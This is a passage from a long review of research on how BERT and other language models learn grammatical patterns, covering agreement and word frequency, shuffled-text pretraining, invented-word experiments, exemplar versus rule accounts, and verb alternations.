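BERT's accuracy depended heavily on the relative frequency of a verb's two forms. On nonce sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when it was at most one sixteenth as common. The most extreme case was "long", which is 490 times as common as "longs" because it is usually an adjective. BERT always chose "long" when it was correct, but it also chose "long" in 98.5% of the sentences that needed "longs".

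Wei and colleagues divided the 60 verbs into two groups of 30. In one group, they varied how often the singular forms appeared in the pretraining text, from 1 to 10,000 times, and held the plural forms at 100 or 1,000. In the other, they varied the plural forms and held the singular forms constant. This let them vary the ratio of the correct form to the incorrect one from 1:100 to 100:1 without changing how often the correct form occurred.

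BERT made more mistakes on a form as the competing form became more common, and these mistakes leaned toward the more frequent form. Wei and Garrette conclude that BERT treats agreement as a preference that competes with frequency, not as a rule it must follow.

### Not knowing a verb's number, or not applying the rule

BERT might predict "add" after a singular subject because it has not learned that "add" is plural, or because it has learned this but does not apply it. Wei and colleagues used two probes to distinguish these cases.

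The subject probe uses BERT's final vector at the verb's blank to predict whether the sentence needs a singular or a plural verb. In the nonce sentences, only the subject reveals the answer, so the probe can succeed only if BERT has identified the subject and encoded its number. The verb probe uses the vector of a visible verb in a sentence whose subject is hidden to predict whether that verb form is singular or plural. The researchers trained the verb probe on other verbs and tested it on the 60 whose frequency they controlled.

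If BERT applied the rule faithfully, its agreement errors would come only from these two kinds of misjudgement. For example, if the subject probe were wrong 10% of the time and the verb probe 15% (invented figures), BERT should make agreement errors at most 25% of the time.

The results for overall frequency fit this well. The verb probe made fewer mistakes on verbs that had occurred more often, while the subject probe's error rate stayed the same. Together, the two error rates came close to BERT's actual error rate on agreement. This suggests that BERT has trouble with rare verbs mostly because it encodes poorly whether they are singular or plural.

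The results for the ratio don't fit a learner whose only weakness is misjudging words. BERT's agreement errors rose steeply the more one verb form outnumbered the other, but the verb probe did equally well at every ratio. BERT therefore chose the wrong form even when the verb's number could be read from its vectors. Wei and colleagues see this as a sign of item-specific learning, but they leave open whether BERT has no rule or has one that frequency overrides. The probe's success also doesn't prove that BERT used the verb's number when it chose.

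A small change to the noisy-rule hypothesis might account for the ratio effect. The hypothesis treats each judgement of number as right or wrong, but a model that computes probabilities can also be unsure. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the subject's being singular, and let *f*<sub>s</sub> and *f*<sub>p</sub> be how often the verb occurs in its singular and plural forms. If singular and plural subjects are about equally common, a sensible learner would weigh the two forms like this:

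P(singular form) : P(plural form) = *p* × *f*<sub>s</sub> : (1 − *p*) × *f*<sub>p</sub>

With *p* = 0.95, *f*<sub>s</sub> = 100 and *f*<sub>p</sub> = 10,000, the ratio is 95 to 500. The learner is 95% sure that the subject is singular, and a probe would correctly classify it as singular, yet the plural form is about five times as probable. On this explanation, BERT has the rule, and frequency matters because BERT is never quite certain whether the subject is singular or plural. If so, the ratio effect should shrink when the subject's number is unmistakable, for example after "these" or "two". Wei and colleagues did not test this.

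### Familiar words in new pairs

Wei and colleagues point out that both words in a new pair were familiar to BERT, and only the combination was missing from the pretraining text. The experiment therefore rules out BERT relying on a list of memorised pairs, but not the exemplar account. Even a crude sense of which words resemble each other would also beat the pair memoriser's 50% error rate.

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, tested words that were new to the model. They pretrained BabyBERTa, a small version of RoBERTa, on 16 million words of Wikipedia into which they had inserted sentences containing invented words. Each word was a single new token with no recognisable spelling. Each inserted sentence occurred between 0 and 100 times, depending on the model. The inserted sentences gave three kinds of evidence.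 For a word that refers to a woman, the test was whether the model preferred "*X* has devoted herself" to "\**X* has devoted himself".

| Evidence | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|
| The correct test sentence itself | *X* has devoted herself |
| The same grammatical point with other words | *X* is painting herself |
| A different structure with other words | *X* judges her work |

When the inserted sentence was the test sentence itself, accuracy generally rose with repetition. When it had the same structure but different words, the model improved in only about half of the seven grammatical tests, and more slowly. These included agreement between an invented noun and its verb. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped, and for transitive verbs they lowered accuracy. In the inserted sentences for these verbs, such as "every lion hunts what no prey can *X*", the invented verb always came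 last. The more often the model saw them, the more it preferred incorrect sentences in which nothing followed the verb. It apparently learned the verb's position, not that the verb takes an object.

Oba and colleagues also tried invented words that looked like English, which the tokenizer split into familiar pieces, and added "s" to the plurals. Without any inserted sentences, the model chose the right verb form for these nouns about 86% of the time, against 62% for the unspellable tokens. It had learned from other words what a final "s" usually means. This generalisation is useful, but it relies on word endings rather than an abstract category of number.

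BabyBERTa saw less than 1% as much text as Wei and colleagues' BERT, so a larger model might have learned more from the same sentences. Both experiments still found that a masked model had to see a word many times to learn whether it was singular or plural, whereas people could infer this from seeing it once.

### Shuffling the words of every sentence

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, altered the whole pretraining text rather than particular verbs. They shuffled every sentence in a collection of books and Wikipedia so that no word stayed in its original place, then pretrained RoBERTa on the result. The shuffled text preserved which words occur in the same sentence but almost nothing of English syntax. For comparison, they trained one RoBERTa on the normal text and another on words drawn at random according to their frequency,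 which removes even the information about which words occur together.

They then fine-tuned the models on unshuffled examples of several language tasks, trained probes on the models' vectors, and ran agreement tests without fine-tuning. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned: does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
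| Fine-tuned: do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Probe: is the subject singular or plural? | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Probe: which word does each word depend on? | 80.4 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| No training: agreement in Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| No training: Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |
| No training: Gulordava and colleagues' nonce sentences | 68.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |

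On the fine-tuning tasks that Sinha and colleagues scored by accuracy, shuffling the words in the pretraining text lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. They conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together. Their models could learn whatever they needed about word order during fine-tuning.

A high score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of grammar learned in pretraining. This problem matters less for Nagata and colleagues' experiment, which used so few training sentences, but a RoBERTa pretrained on shuffled text would be a good control. If that model could also detect the error in "\*visited in Atlanta" after so few examples, detecting it would not require knowledge of what normally follows a verb.

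BERT did much worse at subject-verb agreement when it was retrained on shuffled text. On the Wikipedia sentences, which have at least one noun between the subject and the verb, accuracy fell from 91% to 59%, not far above guessing. When the researchers shuffled blocks of up to four words and kept the words within each block in order, accuracy rose only to 67%. A model that learned only which words appear together in a sentence would therefore do much worse at agreement than a normal one, and BERT's success on these tests must depend on word order.

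The scores on the nonce sentences are nearly equal, but they are too noisy to interpret, with standard deviations of more than ten points. Sinha and colleagues also had to rebalance the nonce and Wikipedia sentences, because the correct verb was usually singular in both sets and a model biased towards singular verbs would have scored too well.

Some probes scored almost as well on models trained on shuffled text as on models trained on normal text. The probe for the subject's number lost less than two points, although the same model could no longer make verbs agree with their subjects. The probe for links between words scored higher on the model trained on random words than on the one trained on shuffled sentences, though the scores varied a lot between runs.

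Shuffled text still keeps some word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in the right order. The model could therefore still benefit from learning which positions are adjacent. Shuffling a short sentence also often leaves neighbouring words together by chance. To test what the models had learned about word order, they trained a classifier to predict from the vectors of two words which came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the model trained on shuffled text, and 50% for a model trained without any information about position.

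The shuffled model lost 8.1 points on average on harder language tasks that depend more on context, such as deciding who "he" refers to in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To solve this example, a model has to identify who explained the theory to whom.

English word order is also often predictable from the words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that after a language model predicts the original order of a shuffled sentence, other models perform almost as well on the reordered sentence as on the original. This helps explain why pretraining on shuffled text reduces performance so little on tasks that depend on meaning. Agreement is different because the words in "the keys to the cabinet" could also be ordered as "the cabinet to the keys", which takes a singular verb.

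### Removing a construction from the text

A researcher can also delete every example of one construction from the training text and check whether the model still learns it. Most such studies, including the best-known ones, use models that predict the next word, so their results may not carry over to BERT.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the construction in "a beautiful five days", where a singular article comes before a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a text of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its sentences. A model was correct if it preferred such a phrase to all four damaged versions, one with the words in the wrong order and the others missing the article, adjective or number. Models trained on the full text were correct about 70% of the time, compared with 47% for those trained without any examples of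 the construction.

A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses even though all four include the same correct phrase. The score of 47% is well above both figures.

The models seem to have learned the construction from similar ones. Phrases such as "a few days is all we need" also treat a plural expression as singular. When the researchers deleted these as well, unseen examples of the "a beautiful five days" construction became 36.5% less probable on average. Deleting an equal amount of other text had little effect. The researchers also replaced the real examples with scrambled ones like "ninety whopping a pages". Although the models had seen the scrambled construction, they learned it less well (37%) than the real one they had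 never seen (43%).

Learners sometimes have to conclude that a construction is impossible. English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", though they have probably never heard "defenestrate" in the passive, but they reject "\*One hour was lasted by the meeting". Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, showed that the judgements of a model trained on 100 million words had a correlation of 0.9 with people's. By editing the training text, they found that a verb became less acceptable in the passive if it occurred often in the active and rarely in the passive, and, separately, if its objects were not things that the action affects. These two causes together did not fully explain the differences between verbs. The model learned partly from individual verbs and partly by generalising across them, much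 as BERT does with agreement.

The choice between "give my friend the racket" and "give the racket to my friend" shows a similar mixture. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained without either type of sentence still preferred one or the other depending on the length of the noun phrases, as people do. Including those sentences in training also affected the preferences.

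Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that make such learning possible. They built on a 2024 study in which Patil and colleagues removed the direct examples of 15 grammatical phenomena, one at a time, and found that next-word models generally lost only a little accuracy. Dai and colleagues trained five models of the same design on the full text, about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they measured how strongly a model preferred the correct sentence in a minimal pair:

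margin = log P(correct sentence) − log P(incorrect sentence)

They then estimated how much each training sentence had contributed to these preferences, using a method called influence functions:

influence of sentence *i* ≈ (1/*N*) *q*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>i</sub>

Here *N* is the number of training sentences, *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the model's error on sentence *i*, and *q* is the gradient of an error measure that is high when the margins are low or negative. The matrix *H* describes how the training error curves around the model's current weights. A sentence gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in much the same direction as training on the minimal pairs would.

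For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the text. Because the scores are only estimates, they tested them by deleting these sentences and training again from the same starting weights. For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy fell more than it did after they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra loss was about 12 points. Deleting the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

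Many of the influential sentences contain part of the structure being tested. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" helps the model choose "this sketch" over "\*this sketches", although it contains neither word. Across the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure this, the influential sentences met the structural conditions for a direct example a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences. Sharing words with the test sentences mattered much less, as accuracy fell less when the researchers instead removed the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary.

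The evidence is weaker for phenomena that the models had hardly learned. Accuracy generally fell most on these, and on one of them, questions in main clauses, the models were right only 31% of the time to begin with, which is worse than guessing. The filters may also have missed some direct examples, since nobody checked the remaining sentences by hand. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to generalise from indirect evidence, including the experiment with invented words in BabyBERTa. In that experiment, the model had to learn the grammar of a single new word from a few dozen sentences, whereas a next-word model that has lost all its examples of a construction still has millions of sentences made of words it knows.

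## Inferring the part of speech of invented words

Oba and colleagues added invented words to BabyBERTa's pretraining text, so the model was trained on them while all of its weights were still changing. Kim and Smolensky instead started from a fully pretrained BERT and taught it two new words from one short sentence each. They modelled the test on a 2004 experiment by Höhle and others, in which infants heard made-up words in a few phrases and then heard new sentences that used them correctly or incorrectly. The infants' head turns showed whether they noticed the difference, while Kim and Smolensky compared BERT's probabilities.

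### One sentence for each new word

The experiment has five steps:

1. Take two of the 1,000 unused tokens in BERT-large's vocabulary, which stand for no word, and call them "blick" and "dax".
2. Give each token a sentence that makes its part of speech clear, such as "A blick needs two people" and "She dax at the group". Both sentences have five words and the new word comes second in both, so its position does not give the answer away.
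3. Freeze all of BERT's weights except the vectors of the two tokens.
4. Train those two vectors on BERT's usual task of filling blanks, with up to 70 passes through the two sentences.
5. Hide a word in other sentences and compare the probabilities of the two tokens there.

One test sentence, "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___", needs a noun, and another, "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", needs a verb. BERT passes if it prefers "blick" in the noun sentence and "dax" in the verb sentence. The only words these sentences share with the teaching sentences are "a" and "the", and the words next to the blank are different.

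All the sentences came from MNLI, a collection outside BERT's pretraining text. The test sentences always differed in length from the teaching sentences. Kim and Smolensky checked them by hand and removed ambiguous ones such as "John is ___", where the blank could be a verb or an adjective. This left 400 test sentences for each pair of categories. They used half to decide when to stop training and half to measure accuracy.

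### How a frozen network can place a new word

BERT scores a candidate word by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. One is the candidate's own vector, *e*, and the other is the vector *h* that the network computes at the blank:

*s* = *e* · *h*

(BERT also adds a fixed number for each word, which the example below leaves out.) Training moves "blick" towards the vector at the blank in "A ___ needs two people" and away from the vector at the blank in "She ___ at the group", where "dax" is the right answer and "blick" is one of the alternatives.

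Suppose that each vector had two numbers instead of BERT-large's 1,024, and that training ended with the vectors in this table. The figures in the table are invented.

| Word | Its vector *e* | Score in "I went to a ___", where *h* = (2, 0.5) | Score in "I ___ with some friends", where *h* = (0.3, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blick | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.10 | 0.66 |
| dax | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.65 | 1.65 |

The sum in the softmax formula is the same for both words, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. In "I went to a ___", "blick" is exp(2.10 − 0.65) ≈ 4.3 times as probable as "dax". In "I ___ with some friends", "dax" is about 2.7 times as probable as "blick". BERT passes both items even if it gives "shop" a thousand times the probability of either invented word.

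The training did not change any of the weights that process the sentence. If it makes "blick" more probable in new sentences, BERT must already have been computing similar vectors at different blanks that need a noun. Otherwise, moving the vector for "blick" towards the vector at one such blank would not make the word more probable at the others.

### Accuracy and speed

BERT scored significantly above the 50% expected from guessing on all six pairs of categories. Its accuracy was highest when telling the new noun from the new verb (88.1%) and lowest when telling a noun from an adverb (67.3%). BERT sometimes favoured one of the two words. When choosing between an adjective and an adverb, it was right in 81.8% of the sentences that needed the adverb but only 60.6% of those that needed the adjective.

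Kim and Smolensky describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for abstraction, because a model might succeed by analogy with a single familiar word.

They also point out that BERT learned slowly. It needed an average of 51 passes through the teaching sentences, with a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) as high as 5, about 100,000 times the rate Devlin and colleagues used to fine-tune the whole network. English speakers often need to hear a new word only once. But the 51 passes repeated the same two sentences, so the later passes gave BERT no new evidence. Kim and Smolensky also kept the version that did best on the sentences they had set aside, so accuracy peaked after roughly 51 passes, and BERT may have beaten chance much earlier.

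A next-word model can learn a new word without being trained on it if its input includes a sentence that teaches the word. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3 8B with Kim and Smolensky's sentences. After one example of each word, the model was right 64% of the time.

They then trained the model to learn words from context. Each training example was five sentences in which a placeholder replaced the same uncommon word, and the model had to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Accuracy on the invented words rose to 83%, although the training changed only the vectors of the placeholder and of a symbol that separates the sentences. Llama could therefore probably already infer a word's category from one sentence, and the trained placeholder triggered this ability. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the model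 does this with abstract categories.

Newer next-word models can also sort invented words into finer classes. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash on invented verbs in sentences that suggested either giving something to someone or moving something somewhere. All three models classified all 40 verbs correctly. They were also at least 90% accurate at separating invented adjectives of the ordinary kind from those like "asleep", which English speakers do not put before a noun.

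### Vectors placed among known words

Misra and Kim investigated where the new words' vectors end up. They drew a two-dimensional map of BERT's vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The map included 500 unambiguous known words from each category. They then repeated Kim and Smolensky's training with sentences such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax!" and tracked the two new words on the map. "Wug" moved towards the known nouns and "dax" towards the known adjectives, wherever they started.

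They also added new words without training BERT on them. They picked random points in the part of the map that known words of a category occupied, converted the points back into full-length vectors, and assigned these to new tokens, 20 for each category. They then ran Kim and Smolensky's test on BERT. The table compares BERT's accuracy on these words with its accuracy on the taught words.

| Pair of categories | Taught from one sentence each | Placed on the map without teaching |
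|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% | 93% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% | 89% |

The untaught words did better than the taught ones on every pair that included adverbs and worse on the other three pairs. BERT can evidently distinguish adverbs from other words when the adverbs' vectors lie in the right region, so its low scores with taught adverbs probably result from how the words were taught. Kim and Smolensky used only two teaching sentences for each pair of categories, and a single sentence may not be enough to identify a word as an adverb, since adverbs can appear in many places.

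This experiment also partly answers Kim and Smolensky's worry about a single familiar word. They suggested checking whether a region of vectors would work as well as a single point, and Misra and Kim found regions that did. A new word's vector does not need to be next to that of "dog" for the word to behave like a noun, because many points among the known nouns work. But the map keeps only two directions out of hundreds, so a taught word that looks close to the nouns on the map could still be far from them in the full space.

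### Rules or resemblance to known words

The best-known argument against stored categories comes from research on how children learn language. In *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) argues for a version of the exemplar account in which speakers compare a new form with many remembered examples at once, giving more weight to those that resemble it in ways that matter for the task.

One of his arguments is that no category has its boundary in the right place. A definition of "table" that covers pool tables and data tables will also cover some chairs. Similarly, English speakers accept "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" but not "\*John laughed Bill". It is hard to define a class of verbs that includes the first two and excludes "laugh" without listing its members. He calls this a lumping-or-splitting dilemma, since broad categories allow impossible forms and narrow ones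 exclude forms that speakers can produce.

He also argues that people are sensitive to details that a category would leave out. For example, they do better with sentences that have "he" as the subject and "it" as the object, and they prefer new past-tense forms that resemble existing ones.

*Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, a commentary on Ambridge's article, argues that there is substantial neural, experimental and computational evidence against his view. Ambridge then changed his position in *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020). He now holds that people store the examples they hear but also represent them again at several levels of abstraction, and he names BERT, ELMo (an earlier language model) and GPT-3 as simulations of this process. He considers a traditional category such as "determiner" only a human-readable approximation of what such networks form. Misra and Kim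 see their results as evidence for this middle position.

Their results do not separate the exemplar account from the rule account. Any analogy depends on a measure of similarity, and BERT's measure has to put "blick" near "dog" and "idea" and away from "bark", although "dog" is much more closely related to "bark" than to "idea". A measure that groups words this way functions much like a stored category.

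The two accounts still make different predictions within a region. If the exemplar account is right, BERT should find a word near the centre of the noun region easier than one at the edge, and a noun placed among words for food should do better in "She ate the ___" than in "She sat on the ___". The ideal rule account predicts neither difference. Misra and Kim give one average for each pair of categories, so we can't tell from their results which account is right on this point. Parts of speech are also an easy test for a rule learner, because almost any noun fits after "in the". Ambridge's objection is more serious for narrower classes, such as the verbs that can take an object.

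Researchers can compare the accounts by building a simple model of each and checking which one makes the same choices as the network. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for GPT-J, which predicts the next word in a text. The researchers invented 50 adjectives, such as "pepulative", for each of four classes and tested whether GPT-J preferred "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness" as the noun. They fitted rule-based and exemplar-based models to the real adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text, compared the models' predictions with GPT-J's choices, and concluded that GPT-J generalises by analogy. But this test concerns word endings, which GPT-J can read from the spelling of the invented word. Kim and Smolensky's tokens have no spelling, so BERT had to rely on the sentence.

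In a similar comparison for meaning, an analogy model matched people's answers less closely than a language model did. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, studied questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" Their analogy model stores people's answers for 279 common phrases, such as "counterfeit watch", and answers questions about a new phrase from up to five similar ones. On 180 phrases that never occurred in a very large collection of web text, its best distance from people's answers was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B (0 is a perfect match).

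The analogy model also explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's performance across phrases. Ross and colleagues conclude that Llama does not rely on analogy alone. However, the analogy model had only 279 phrases to draw on, while Llama has read vastly more text, and they acknowledge that so few phrases may have held the analogy model back.

### Verb classes before individual verbs

Another way to compare the accounts is to observe a model while it learns. Jian and Manning did this with GPT-2 small, which is not a masked model, using 450 versions saved during its 400,000 training steps. They tested four classes of verbs that take a preposition. For example, they compared 35 verbs like "give" and "sell" with 36 verbs like "go" and "walk". Both classes occur before "to the ___", but the blank is usually a person or group after the first class and a place after the second.

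For each verb *v*, they collected real sentences that stopped just before the noun and averaged the model's predictions over them:

P<sub>v</sub>(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> P(*x* | sentence *i*)

They then measured how much the predictions for two verbs differed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

H is entropy, which is high when a prediction is spread over many words and low when it is concentrated on a few. D is 0 when the model makes identical predictions for two verbs, and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed about 0.69. As an invented example, suppose that "public" and "airport" were the only possible nouns, and that the model gave "public" a probability of 0.8 after "give", 0.6 after "sell" and 0.1 after "go". Then D would be 0.024 for "give" and "sell" but 0.275 for "give" and "go".

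Jian and Manning used these distances to find out when GPT-2 began to distinguish between verbs. They counted a verb as sorted into its class when a statistical test showed that it was closer to verbs in its own class than to verbs in the other. They took growth in the average distance within a class as a sign that the model had begun to learn about individual verbs.

For "give" verbs and "go" verbs, the difference between the classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences within a class. For the other two classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training, long after the gap between classes had peaked. Jian and Manning conclude that the model learns abstractions first and the peculiarities of each verb later.

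To check whether the training text alone could explain this order, they used a comparison learner that only counted which words occurred after each verb. It showed the reverse order, with individual verbs diverging before the classes separated.

However, GPT-2 did not always learn a rule in its most general form. Jian and Manning also tested whether it expected a noun after "The person thinks that they sold the land to" but not after "The person that they sold the land to". In the second, "the person" is already the one who received the land. The model began to make this distinction at about step 950 for verbs like "speak" and at about step 1,900 for verbs like "give". A learner with a single rule for all relative clauses should have begun to make it for both at the same time.

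### Memorisers that seem to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski tested whether the order of learning can distinguish the two accounts. They simulated learners that only memorised, estimating what follows each verb from that verb's own examples alone. The 71 artificial verbs fell into two classes. Each verb was more likely to be followed by a particular 50 of 1,000 words, and verbs in the same class shared more of these words than verbs in different classes.

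Some of the learners still appeared to learn abstractions first, because the two measures work differently. The class measure only compares distances, so it can detect that "give" is closer to "sell" than to "go" even when all three are almost identical. Houghton and Kapatsinski's version of the measure for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed 0.01.

Their simplest learner starts with no knowledge, giving every word the same probability, and moves steadily towards the true probabilities:

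estimate = (1 − *α*) × uniform + *α* × true

Here *α* grows from 0 to 1 as learning goes on. With the invented probabilities for "give", "sell" and "go" as the true ones, the distances grow like this:

| Progress (*α*) | "give" and "sell" | "give" and "go" | Is "give" closer to "sell"? | Is the distance within the class above 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.063 | yes | no |
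| 1 | 0.024 | 0.275 | yes | yes |

The learner picks up everything about each verb at the same rate, but the class difference shows first because the test for it counts a difference of any size. In Houghton and Kapatsinski's 5,400 simulations of this learner, the class difference appeared first in 85% of runs. In most of the other runs, the classes barely differed or the verbs' preferences varied widely.

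Their other learner counts words, as Jian and Manning's comparison learner did. It estimates the probability of a word *t* after a verb like this:

estimate = (count of *t* + *k*) / (*n* + *k* × 1,000)

Here *n* is the number of words the learner has seen after the verb, and a higher *k* makes each new word change its estimates less. Suppose the first word it sees after "give" is "museum". With *k* = 0.001, the estimate for "museum" jumps from 0.001 to about 0.5. With *k* = 1, it rises only to about 0.002. A low *k* therefore gives the first word a large effect, and the estimates for verbs of the same class quickly diverge. With a high *k*, chance differences have little effect, so the learner can pick up the pattern that verbs of a class share.

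| *k* | Classes first | Individual verbs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% |

In the remaining runs, the two appeared together or at least one never appeared. When some verbs were much more common than others, the order still depended on *k*, but classes came first only at higher values, from about 3 to 5.

Jian and Manning's comparison learner therefore shows only what happens with one degree of caution, and their evidence does not establish that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski do not claim the opposite, and their artificial verbs are much simpler than real ones.

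They suggest that GPT-2 may behave like a cautious learner because it combines evidence from similar contexts. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested this by further training GPT-2 on a small artificial language. Each string consisted of one of 110 new tokens, then X or Y, then A or B. How often A followed depended partly on whether the string contained X or Y and partly on the first token. For such data, a standard statistical method, hierarchical regression, estimates the chance of A after a particular token roughly as follows:

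estimate = *w* × (average for this token) + (1 − *w*) × (average for its group)

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *c*)

Here *n* is how often the token has occurred, and *c* is smaller when the tokens in a group differ more. With *c* = 5, a token seen 5 times gets half its estimate from its group, and one seen 95 times gets 5%.

GPT-2's predictions followed a similar pattern. After one pass through the data, it treated all strings with X alike. By the twentieth pass, it had learned to tell them apart, although its predictions still depended more on the group for rare tokens than for common ones. Its predictions came closest to the true probabilities after 11 passes. With more training, the effect of frequency faded, but the group still had a small influence after 50 passes.

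A learner that shares evidence in this way is not a pure memoriser, because what it learns about one word affects its predictions for others. A pure memoriser, however cautious, would have to guess on Kim and Smolensky's test, so BERT's success rules out pure memorisation, which the order of learning cannot do. Running the test on versions of BERT saved during pretraining would show when it starts to apply what it has learned about familiar words to new ones.

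## Extending invented nouns and verbs to new sentence patterns

Even if BERT identifies "dax" as a verb, it must still learn which sentence patterns the verb fits. "Sell a car to Tom" can become "sell Tom a car", but "surrender a car to Tom" cannot become "\*surrender Tom a car". Linguists call such a pair of patterns an alternation, and this one is the dative alternation. Beth Levin described more than 80 alternations in a 1993 catalogue of English verbs.

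Thrush and colleagues used 28 of Levin's verb alternations to test whether BERT-large, after exposure to a new verb in one sentence pattern, would also predict it in the partner pattern.

### One pattern taught, its partner tested

For the dative, BERT got one teaching sentence:

The ___ will dax a ___ to the ___

Each blank is a mask symbol. The researchers hid every content word except the verb so that BERT could not use their meanings, for example by connecting "tennis racket" and "friend" with giving. That left only the word order, the preposition, the articles and "will" as clues. The researchers trained BERT on the sentence for ten passes and let only the new word's weights change.

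The researchers then hid the verb as well. They compared its probability in the taught pattern's partner, "The ___ will ___ the ___ a ___", where the second blank is the verb, with its average probability in patterns that do not alternate with the taught one, such as "The ___ will ___ the ___ for the ___". BERT passed if the verb was more probable in the partner pattern. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each pattern with different random starting points, and tested every alternation in both directions.

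BERT was right 82% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, and almost every time in about half of the tests. It generally did well when both patterns had an object and only the arrangement changed, as in "spray paint on the wall" and "spray the wall with paint". It did worse when one of the patterns had no object, as in "the boy will dress himself" and "the boy will dress".

Thrush and colleagues also tested the new verb's vector directly. For each alternation, they trained a linear classifier to separate known verbs that take part in it from known verbs that do not, then applied the classifier to the new verb's vector. The classifiers were right 69% of the time on new verbs. They were right 99.2% of the time on their training verbs, but vectors in BERT-large have 1,024 numbers, which is enough to separate a short list of words by accidental features. The 69% is above chance, but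 one sentence evidently moved the new verb's vector only part of the way towards those of the verbs it should have grouped with.

### A bias towards objects

BERT failed mostly when it had seen a verb with an object and had to accept it without one. After the teaching sentence "The ___ will dax", it favoured the partner with an object, "The ___ will dax themself", about 75% of the time. After the sentence with "themself", it favoured the partner without an object only about 25% of the time. Nearly all the scores below 25% came from this second kind of case. Thrush and colleagues suggest that BERT treats taking an object as the default for a verb it has hardly seen.

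The scoring method probably exaggerates this bias. An object directly follows the verb in 41 of the 56 patterns, so most of the patterns used for comparison contain objects. When BERT has just seen a verb with an object, that verb fits most of these patterns well, and a partner pattern without an object has to score above their average. A learner that stuck to what it had seen would fail in the same way. Comparing against equal numbers of patterns with and without objects would have been fairer.

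A test without this problem supports the same conclusion. Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs on about a million words of newspaper text and tested each verb with and without an object. For example, the networks had to prefer "The doctor can cure the patient today" to "\*The doctor can cure today", and "The doctor slept today" to "\*The doctor slept the patient today". In active sentences, the two networks that also learned to predict each sentence's grammatical structure were more accurate on transitive verbs than on intransitive ones, but the plain LSTM was not. In passives, all the networks were more accurate on transitive verbs, especially among verbs they had seen only a few times. These networks are much smaller than BERT and are not masked models.

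A model that shows a preference in such tests may not show it in the text it writes. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports a search through text written by next-word models such as Transformer-XL. The researchers found no confirmed case where a model gave an object to a verb that had appeared only without one in training, and no case where a verb seen in only one form of the dative alternation was used in the other. But they found no such cases in human-written text either, so the absence is only weak evidence that the models could not produce them.

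### A possible link to missed errors

The bias might help explain why the detector built by Nagata and colleagues was slowest to learn errors like "\*We agree it". If BERT tends to predict an object after a verb, then "it" after "agree" will stand out less than the superfluous "about" in "\*discuss about it". Neither group of researchers makes this connection, so it is only an inference.

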